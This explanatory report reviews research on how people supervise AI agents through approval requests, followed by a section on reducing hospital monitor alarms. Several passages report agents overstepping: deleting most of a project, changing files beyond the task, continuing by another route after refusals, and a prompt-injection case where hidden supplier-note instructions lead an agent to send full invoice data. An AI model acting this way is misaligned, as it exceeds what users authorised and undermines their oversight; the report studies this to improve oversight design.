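Users who accept 93% of requests refuse 70 in every 1,000, so in this example nearly all of their refusals must have some other reason. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. An approval rate therefore mostly reflects how well the agent is doing its job, and it can be the same whether users catch every dangerous request or none of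 them.

| How a user answers 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous | Approved | Danger stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous one | 99.9% | Yes |
| Approves everything | 100% | No |
| Refuses the dangerous one and 69 unhelpful ones | 93% | Yes |
| Refuses 70 unhelpful ones, but the dangerous one looks routine | 93% | No |

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may propose fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most often may have stopped answering requests by hand.

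Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for a single action. This suggests that users read the plans. It is weaker evidence that they don't read the single-action requests, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject it over any one of them. If each step of a 16-step plan independently had a 3% chance of being unacceptable, a user who read everything would reject 39% of such plans.

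Approval rates are more informative when dangers are common. For *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) collected 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, so the 7% of players who approved everything were not checking. But the average player also missed a third of the threats, despite knowing that the game tested their ability to spot them. Some of those misses probably came from players who were paying attention but didn't recognize a bad command.

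### Do reviewers of agent-written code become less careful?

A better way to detect a decline is to follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for code review, in which a person decides whether a finished change should go into a project. An agent submits its change as a *pull request*, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or just comments. The study used public records from GitHub, a site where developers share code, to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

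Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time. The approval rate rose from 30.1% before the midpoint to 36.8% after it. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. They also sorted the reviews into ten equal groups by how many agent reviews the person had already done.

| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews approving the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
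| Reviews asking for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The number of inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The comparison of early and late reviews is more reliable than the deciles because the same 400 people did both sets of reviews. Depending on how the researchers formed the deciles, the last ones may contain mostly the busiest reviewers, who may have been more likely to approve from the start.

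Even in the last decile, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals. A pull request can receive several reviews before someone approves it, so this figure doesn't measure how many changes the reviewers eventually approved. But people who still comment or object in most of their reviews are not literally rubber-stamping.

Approval rates rose for agents' pull requests but fell for human-written ones in the same projects. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of the human-written pull requests. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents and 37.8% for humans. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the agents' rate, which reached 41.7% in July. This comparison uses monthly averages and does not track individual reviewers.

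### Is this habituation or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them to approve more, or they may have begun to inspect less out of habit. The researchers favor habit, made worse by workload, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose approval rate stayed stable commented about as much as before. They think reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

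However, improving agents would produce the same pattern, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on and more to approve. The number of comments also doesn't show how much of the code reviewers read. The timing data are inconclusive too. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time before anyone opened the pull request, and the researchers did not measure how long people spent reading.

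The comparison with human-written code rules out a general drop in standards, but not an improvement in the agents, which would also raise approval only for agent-written code. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so reviewers weren't simply seeing easier changes, but size is a poor guide to quality.

The best evidence that better code doesn't explain the rise in approvals comes from Yu and colleagues, who predicted approval for 343 reviewers from both the number of earlier reviews and the date. Experience predicted approval, and the date contributed little. If software updates were responsible, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and some records contain only ten reviews, so the analysis can't separate the two effects well. Experience can also raise approval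 without making reviewers less careful. They learn which tasks an agent handles reliably, and those who also assign the work may learn to describe it better.

Approval clearly rose only among reviewers of GitHub's Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller and could be zero. But among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by a similar nine or ten points for Copilot, Codex and Devin. This fits a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in one product, though the analysis covers only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

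Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. Their results therefore fit justified trust about as well as habituation. A count of the bugs found after approval would help to distinguish the two.

### Does careful code review carry over to commands?

Even if habituation explained all of the change in Yu's reviewers, reviewing code is a different task from answering an approval request. A code reviewer sees a finished change, can test it and take hours over it, and can usually reverse it later. A developer answering an approval request sees one step in the middle of a task while the agent waits. Once approved, the action runs immediately and may leave no trace in the code. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password.

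Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about reviewing code and approving actions. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of this group, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Across the whole sample, 64% often approved at least one of the seven kinds of action in the survey without close review. The share for any single kind was much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Many developers therefore seem to be selective about which actions they review closely. Skipping close review of a harmless action can also be a sensible use of time.

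Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review, so requests may get the least scrutiny where people delegate the most. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and face more requests.

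Developers who checked the line-by-line changes in their code were less likely to rubber-stamp destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action. The survey can't establish causes, so these developers may simply be more careful people. It also recorded each person's habits only once, so it can't show whether anyone had become less careful.

### What do developers say about their own attention?

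*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third of the 107 (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

These shares overlap, because a person can read requests carefully at work and approve them by default on a hobby project. The answers also depended on the wording. On a separate question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, and only 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. The researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful, because the survey figure relies on people's own accounts.

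The interviews suggest several reasons people stop checking requests. One person worried about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming and "after that, I stopped caring". That could be either habituation or a reasonable decision to pay less attention to them. Another stopped reading when a delivery was due in three hours, which is closer to overload. A third still checked each request and found it exhausting.

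Refusing can also seem pointless. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether this approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Similarly, nurses in Bonafide's study answered alarms for lethal rhythms much faster than other alarms. Becoming less careful about routine requests does little harm if people still examine the risky ones. But a dangerous command can look routine, so people may not recognize the risk.

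### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions, which avoid the problem of self-report, to examine how people's use changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5%.

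Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and counts against the idea that they have simply stopped paying attention. But interruptions increase partly because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

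The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the beginning, preferring to let the agent run even in their first week. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions when a single command can do the damage, because a deletion can finish before a person watching the screen has understood it. The median turn lasts 45 seconds. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action.

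Anthropic's internal data offer some support for the idea that greater trust was justified. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Most actions also seem to be low-stakes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, although the estimate relies on Claude's own classification and covers many products besides Claude Code.

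### How do people avoid the requests altogether?

Users who are tired of approval requests can turn some or all of them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests switched off.

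These choices make the 93% and 97% figures harder to interpret, because the figures count only the requests that still appear. Once a user turns off the requests, every action goes ahead unexamined and the approval rate excludes it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission (2026)* compared five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to answering requests is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

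Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, that show what can happen next. Most came from GitHub issues, where users report problems with software. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks that would work or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. Agents had most often overwritten or deleted files, and 42% of the reports of harm or attacks involved files outside the project.

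Zhong and colleagues say that users turn on automatic approval despite the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Approval requests can also make users give up other safeguards. Some agents run commands in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what the commands can affect. When the sandbox blocks a legitimate command, the agent may ask to run it again without those limits. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind lead users to disable the sandbox.

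Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, while 25% of Claude Code sessions start with approval requests switched off. The similar figures give no clear sign that such sessions go wrong unusually often, but they cover different products and periods, so the match may be a coincidence. The reports therefore cannot show how much more dangerous it is to work without approval requests. They also don't show that users switched requests off because of fatigue, since some may have wanted an agent that ran alone from the start.

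### How strong is the case for rubber-stamping?

Developers' survey answers and settings are good evidence that many of them let some of an agent's actions through without examining them. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so this could reflect either good judgment or carelessness.

There is moderate evidence that people start out careful and become less so. A third of respondents in one survey noticed this in themselves, but the trend among code reviewers has other plausible explanations. The most direct evidence is from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers were less likely to refuse a planted dangerous command after they had answered many requests. Approving that command would have been wrong however much the testers had come to trust the agent.

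How often this decline lets real harm through is much less certain. The usage data do not separate dangerous requests from safe ones, so they cannot show how many dangerous ones users approved. Researchers can measure this when they control what the agent does, as in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)*, where a simulated agent is designed to go beyond the user's request.

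## Do people notice when the action they are asked to approve oversteps?

People approve actions that overstep for at least three reasons. Some don't look at the request. Some read it but don't understand what the action will do or how it relates to their instructions. Others understand the action and agree to it, though they never asked for it. Experiments with scripted actions can help tell these reasons apart.

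### An assistant that goes too far

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan analyzed the decisions of 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each with a plain description. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the person's private messages. The simulation involved no real money, messages or files.

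Yan compared three designs:

- **Asking about everything.** People allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** An AI model had compared each action with the task beforehand. It let eight through and passed ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, people set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

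| | Asking about everything | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules had the least protection, together blocking 97 of 245 overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with model review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from model review was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

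People who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, and with model review the figure was 96.9%, so the better results did not come from refusing everything.

### Why did people's own rules protect them least?

Of the 140 rules the 35 people set, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically", so people were asked to approve most of the overreaching actions. Of the 245 overreaching actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "do it automatically" rules let 15 through. People saw the other 199 and approved 133.

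If they had refused those 199 as often as the people who decided everything, they would have blocked about 61% of all the overreach, slightly more than that group did. Nearly all of the lost protection came from the answers people gave later, and little from the rules themselves.

It is harder to explain why they approved so much more. People who chose "never" for private information did not see those requests, so those who did see them were probably more lenient. This can explain at most part of the gap, because the 39.6% counts everyone, including those whose rules blocked the action. The standing-rules group also did not seem more permissive beforehand. All participants had answered eight questions about similar actions before the session, and adjusting for those answers reduced the gap in approval rates between standing rules and model review only from 20.6 to 19.5 points.

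Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this. Participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, so that feeling is a poor indicator of how well a design protects them.

"Ask me first" leaves each decision for later, although it looks like a cautious compromise between the other two options. The clearest example is private information, where 23 of 35 people chose to be asked. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything necessary. People could not have known this when they set the rule, and in the other categories "never" also blocked 11 necessary actions, so it was reasonable to want to decide case by case. But people then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

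### Did fewer requests bring more scrutiny?

Model review cut the number of requests people saw from 18 to 10 and nearly doubled the share that were overreach. People approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% when they decided every request. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement we would expect if people approve carelessly because they see too many requests or because too few of them matter.

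People spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8. Some of that increase must have come from the model removing easy requests, such as adding the trip to a calendar. Any extra attention did not lead to more refusals, so reducing the number of prompts did not by itself improve scrutiny.

This is a weak test of confirmation fatigue, though. Participants finished the study in about 11 minutes, and eighteen requests are unlikely to wear anyone out or teach them how often a request matters. Someone who answers hundreds of requests a week might benefit much more from getting fewer requests, as the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests.

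Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but then recruited more people only for the standing rules. Among the 94 people from the random stage, those with standing rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than those who decided everything themselves. The later recruits therefore did not create the result, but only 16 of those 94 had set rules.

### Did people overlook the overreach or agree with it?

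| Overreaching action | Approved: asking about everything | Approved: model review | Approved: standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
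| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of these approvals, because the descriptions were about as clear as those in the table. The remaining explanations are that people didn't look at what they were approving, or that they looked and agreed with it.

Only seven of the 34 people who decided on every request approved the public post, so at most seven can have approved everything without reading. Even if all seven did, they gave at most 49 of the group's 96 approvals of overreach. The other 47 or more came from people who refused the post but allowed something else they hadn't requested. Some of them may have read carelessly at times, but a good share probably saw what the assistant proposed and didn't mind.

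Many of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, but asked participants to make decisions as if supervising a new assistant and didn't tell them to refuse such actions. Someone who accepts $12 of travel insurance may want it, and calling the airport is a mild step that plenty of travelers would welcome. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action themselves approved 32% of the remaining overreach, and people with standing rules approved 61% of the remaining overreach they saw.

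People with standing rules approved 24 of 56 requests for kinds of overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or have found it harder to refuse a specific offer than a general idea.

Developers say they consider whether a request fits the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit. One interviewee asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Because the agent already had permission, it didn't need approval for the extra changes.

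The same outcome can result from inattention or agreement. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent operating a screen. In some successes, the supervisor had not noticed the manipulative design, and in others, the supervisor liked the agent's choice.

### When a harmless-looking step completes a forbidden sequence

Yan's participants could recognize each overreach from the request itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where that is not possible. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor.

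The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is ordinary. Even someone who reads every word of the request has no reason to refuse it. The request is dangerous only because of an earlier step that it doesn't show.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person 12 requests to approve or deny, half of which were unsafe. Each person saw one of four displays. The two most detailed displays contained the same facts. One listed the agent's earlier steps in order, while the other connected the relevant steps and put their combined effect in a sentence above the buttons. In the invoice case, this sentence stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

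| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

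Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing them the full log instead of the short description cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 points. Arranging the same facts around the consequence cut them by another 8.3 points, but this second effect is uncertain because the adjusted difference of 7.9 points had a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

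The consequence display also did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two detailed displays. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram might work better.

The consequence display gave people better information but slowed them down. At the median speeds in the study, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the display, compared with about 27 minutes with short descriptions. People also refused more safe requests with the display, 17 of 120 compared with 10 with short descriptions.

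These refusals would matter much more outside the laboratory, where unsafe requests are far rarer. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the consequence display, they would refuse about 142 safe requests and have a 76% chance of stopping the unsafe one. With so many needless refusals, people would probably start approving more readily. Rare dangers are also easier to miss, so in practice people would probably approve more than the 24.2% of unsafe requests they approved in the study.

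The display also depends on a system that can work out the consequence correctly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does, rather than relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alerts in 120 safe cases.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. The number of runs that ended in an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. However, the monitor needs a complete record. When part was missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

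Every consequence statement the volunteers saw was correct, so the study did not test the effect of confident statements that are wrong. Such statements could mislead people more than a bare request would.

### Can people check carefully and still miss an error?

A person who looks closely at an agent's work may still look at the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious defect that made an automatic test fail in two others. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the test but broke a written requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

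These participants were signing off finished code, which gave them more time and more ways to check than an approval request usually does. They still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

In most of the failures, people had checked something. They went beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks. But they examined a risk relevant to the task in only 40, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. They recognized the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. Of the other two fixes, one came from a generic check and one from reading the code.

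In one task, the agent's code had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the error, and asking the agent to check its own work did not necessarily help. A person could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. To think of that test, they had to notice that refunds were a likely place for an error.

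Programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, people fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks in the second half were more relevant, though no more frequent, and they were better at recognizing what the checks showed.

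The participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing. Neither device gave a reliable sign of good oversight. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect shifted their gaze less often than those who missed it, with 147 fixations a minute compared with 167. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other shifted their gaze more often during the task where they fixed it. Heart and breathing measures did not differ between successes and failures.

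Time on task was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But some of the extra time may have been spent fixing the defect after they found it.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but a single success afterward may be enough to make them relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

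### Do clearer displays improve judgment?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the agent's standard display, a long record of its steps with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed.

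The researchers then tried three shorter displays. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the questions were. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step, which is harder to see in a flowchart than the plan itself.

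For the third study, the team built a display around the checklist and linked each item to the agent's record. Participants judged 48 answers with the new display and 48 with the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants judged 37 correctly with the new display and 35 with the old. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. When they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old. With 12 participants, these differences are imprecise.

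The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick, which gave people another reason to believe the agent's mistaken account. In Hossain's study, the facts came from an independent record. There, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so the source of the facts may not explain the difference.

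### What should an approval request show?

The most useful addition to an approval request is probably the user's own instruction, word for word. Without it, people have to compare the action with their memory of what they asked for. The request should also show the exact action that will run, its combined effect with earlier steps, the evidence for that effect, and any gaps in that evidence. These are the four principles behind Hossain's display.

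In the invoice example, the request could read: "You asked for summary totals only. This email would send the auditor a file made from the full invoice rows." A user could understand that without opening the file or remembering how the agent made it.

Two further details would help people judge an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether and how they can undo it. The same delete command is much more serious when the file has no backup. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies also valued a list of the agent's assumptions. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two people noticed.

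None of this helps people who don't look. It should most help those who look but don't understand, which is also where Hossain's results are most encouraging. For people who agree to actions they never requested, the obvious remedy is to tell them that the action is not part of the task. Neither Yan nor Hossain tested this. Yan's requests described the action but not whether the task required it, and Hossain's display left people to compare the consequence with their instructions themselves. Such a label might make people think before buying the airport lounge pass. Some would still buy it, but they would be better informed.

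People also need a clearer way to refuse. An agent denied permission to read a password file might look for the same password elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore suggests letting people choose between refusing only that action and refusing any action that would achieve the same result.

A request with all these details takes longer to read, so people may not read it. In the same survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that software should make the important parts easier to find instead of simply showing more.

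## What has cut hospital alarms and alerts, and were patients still safe?

Hospitals can reduce monitor alarms by changing when an alarm sounds, improving the signal the monitor receives, or monitoring fewer patients. Several hospitals have cut their alarms by more than half in these ways. It is harder to establish that patients were still safe, because alarm counts don't show whether any of the eliminated alarms would have mattered.

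### How can a hospital make its monitors quieter?

The simplest change is to widen the default limits. If the low-oxygen alarm sounds at 85% instead of 90%, it stays silent for dips that stop between those levels, but it also sounds later for a patient who is deteriorating.

A delay makes the monitor wait, often for 10 or 15 seconds, and sound only if the reading is still outside the limit. This removes alarms for brief dips. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of one unit's lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, although some may have ended because a nurse had already helped the baby. A delay also postpones each real alarm by a known number of seconds, whereas a lower limit postpones it by however long the patient's oxygen takes to fall further.

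*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% would remove up to 30% of that unit's low-oxygen alarms. Delaying the alarms by ten seconds would remove up to 42%, and both changes together would remove up to 55%. The true reductions would be smaller, because some patients whose oxygen reached 89% would also have crossed the new limit.

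Hospitals can reduce alarms by adjusting the limits for the few patients who trigger most of them. According to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, 9% to 25% of patients produce most of the alarms on hospital wards. A nurse can raise the heart rate limit for someone whose heart always beats fast without affecting other patients. But the nurse has to notice the pattern, choose a safe limit, and change it again if the patient's condition changes.

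As the sticky electrodes on a patient's chest dry out and come loose, the signal worsens, and the monitor raises an alarm about the connection or mistakes interference for an abnormal rhythm. In one of the studies covered by *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, changing the electrodes daily cut alarms per bed by 46%, though the researchers did not test whether the drop could be due to chance. In a randomized trial, disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms for a lost signal than reusable ones, but about as many caused by interference. These remedies carry little risk because the alarms they remove contain no information about the patient. They would have helped less at UCSF, where few of the false rhythm alarms came with a poor signal.

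Finally, hospitals can monitor fewer patients. One hospital redesigned its order form for heart monitoring so that doctors had to give a reason, and the form then set the duration that American Heart Association guidelines recommend. Monitoring fell immediately and stayed lower. If doctors stop monitoring the patients least likely to have a crisis, a larger share of the remaining alarms should also be for real crises. But a patient taken off the monitor too early could have a crisis without setting off an alarm.

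### What happened to the patients?

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of such remedies, of which only five measured safety.

| Setting and remedy | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery room: oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6%, compared with 2% |
| Adult ward: oxygen monitoring for everyone, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day afterward; no earlier count | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
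| Children's ward: wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes and earlier end to monitoring | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deterioration |
| Heart unit: disposable wires | 29% fewer for lost signals | No adverse outcomes |
| Boston heart unit: wider limits and new alarm priorities | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |

The recovery room study was the only randomized trial of wider limits, and the only one of the five studies to find a disadvantage for patients. With the lower limit, about four more patients in every 100 had a true spell of low oxygen lasting over a minute. The alarm is supposed to help staff prevent such spells, though a spell is not in itself an injury. The researchers also calculated that keeping the limit at 90% and adding a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as lowering the limit did. That delay would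 have made staff slower to detect sudden, severe falls in oxygen.

The adult ward study has the most encouraging results. Besides the fall in rescues, transfers to intensive care dropped from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. But the hospital had added continuous monitoring to a ward where most patients previously had none, which may explain the improvement. The study suggests that monitors can protect patients while sounding only four times a day, but it did not compare wide limits with narrow ones.

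The children's ward combined four remedies, so its results don't show which ones mattered. Paine and colleagues concluded that the most promising remedies were wider alarm limits, delays before alarms sound, disposable wires and daily electrode changes, but that these were still unproven.

### How did Boston Medical Center cut alarms by 89%?

The best-known project, which Whalen and colleagues published in 2014, took place in a 24-bed heart unit at Boston Medical Center. The unit's monitors produced an average of 87,823 audible alarms a week before the six-week pilot and 9,967 during it, according to Medical Xpress' *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (2014). Alarms went from one every seven seconds somewhere on the unit to one a minute.

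Heart-rate alarms accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction, falling from 62,793 a week to 3,970. HealthExec's *Boston Medical Center innovation reduces alarm fatigue* reports that the hospital widened the default limits for slow and fast heart rates. It also raised these alarms from "warning" to "crisis", so a nurse now had to respond to them. Two nurses together could change a patient's limits with a doctor's approval.

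Under the old settings, a warning could sound again and again without anyone having to deal with the cause. Making these alarms more urgent helped eliminate many alarms because nurses then had to respond to every heart-rate alarm, which gave them a strong reason to change limits that didn't suit the patient. The hospital also made the change for safety, because its records showed that warnings often came before life-threatening rhythms.

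The unit's noise level fell from 90 to 72 decibels, and the share of nurses who called the noise acceptable rose from none to 64%. Boston then extended the changes to its other medical and surgical units, where Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that alarms fell from about 1 million a week to 400,000. That 60% reduction is still large, but it suggests that the pilot unit had unusual room for improvement, since it started with about 523 audible alarms per bed per day, nearly three times the rate at UCSF.

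There is much less evidence about safety. Staff reviewed incident reports every day during the six-week pilot and found none about harm involving heart monitoring. But incident reports miss harm that nobody notices or writes down, and six weeks is a short time to look for a rare event. If the unit normally averaged one such event a year, there would be an 89% chance of seeing none in six weeks, and still a 71% chance if the new settings had tripled that rate.

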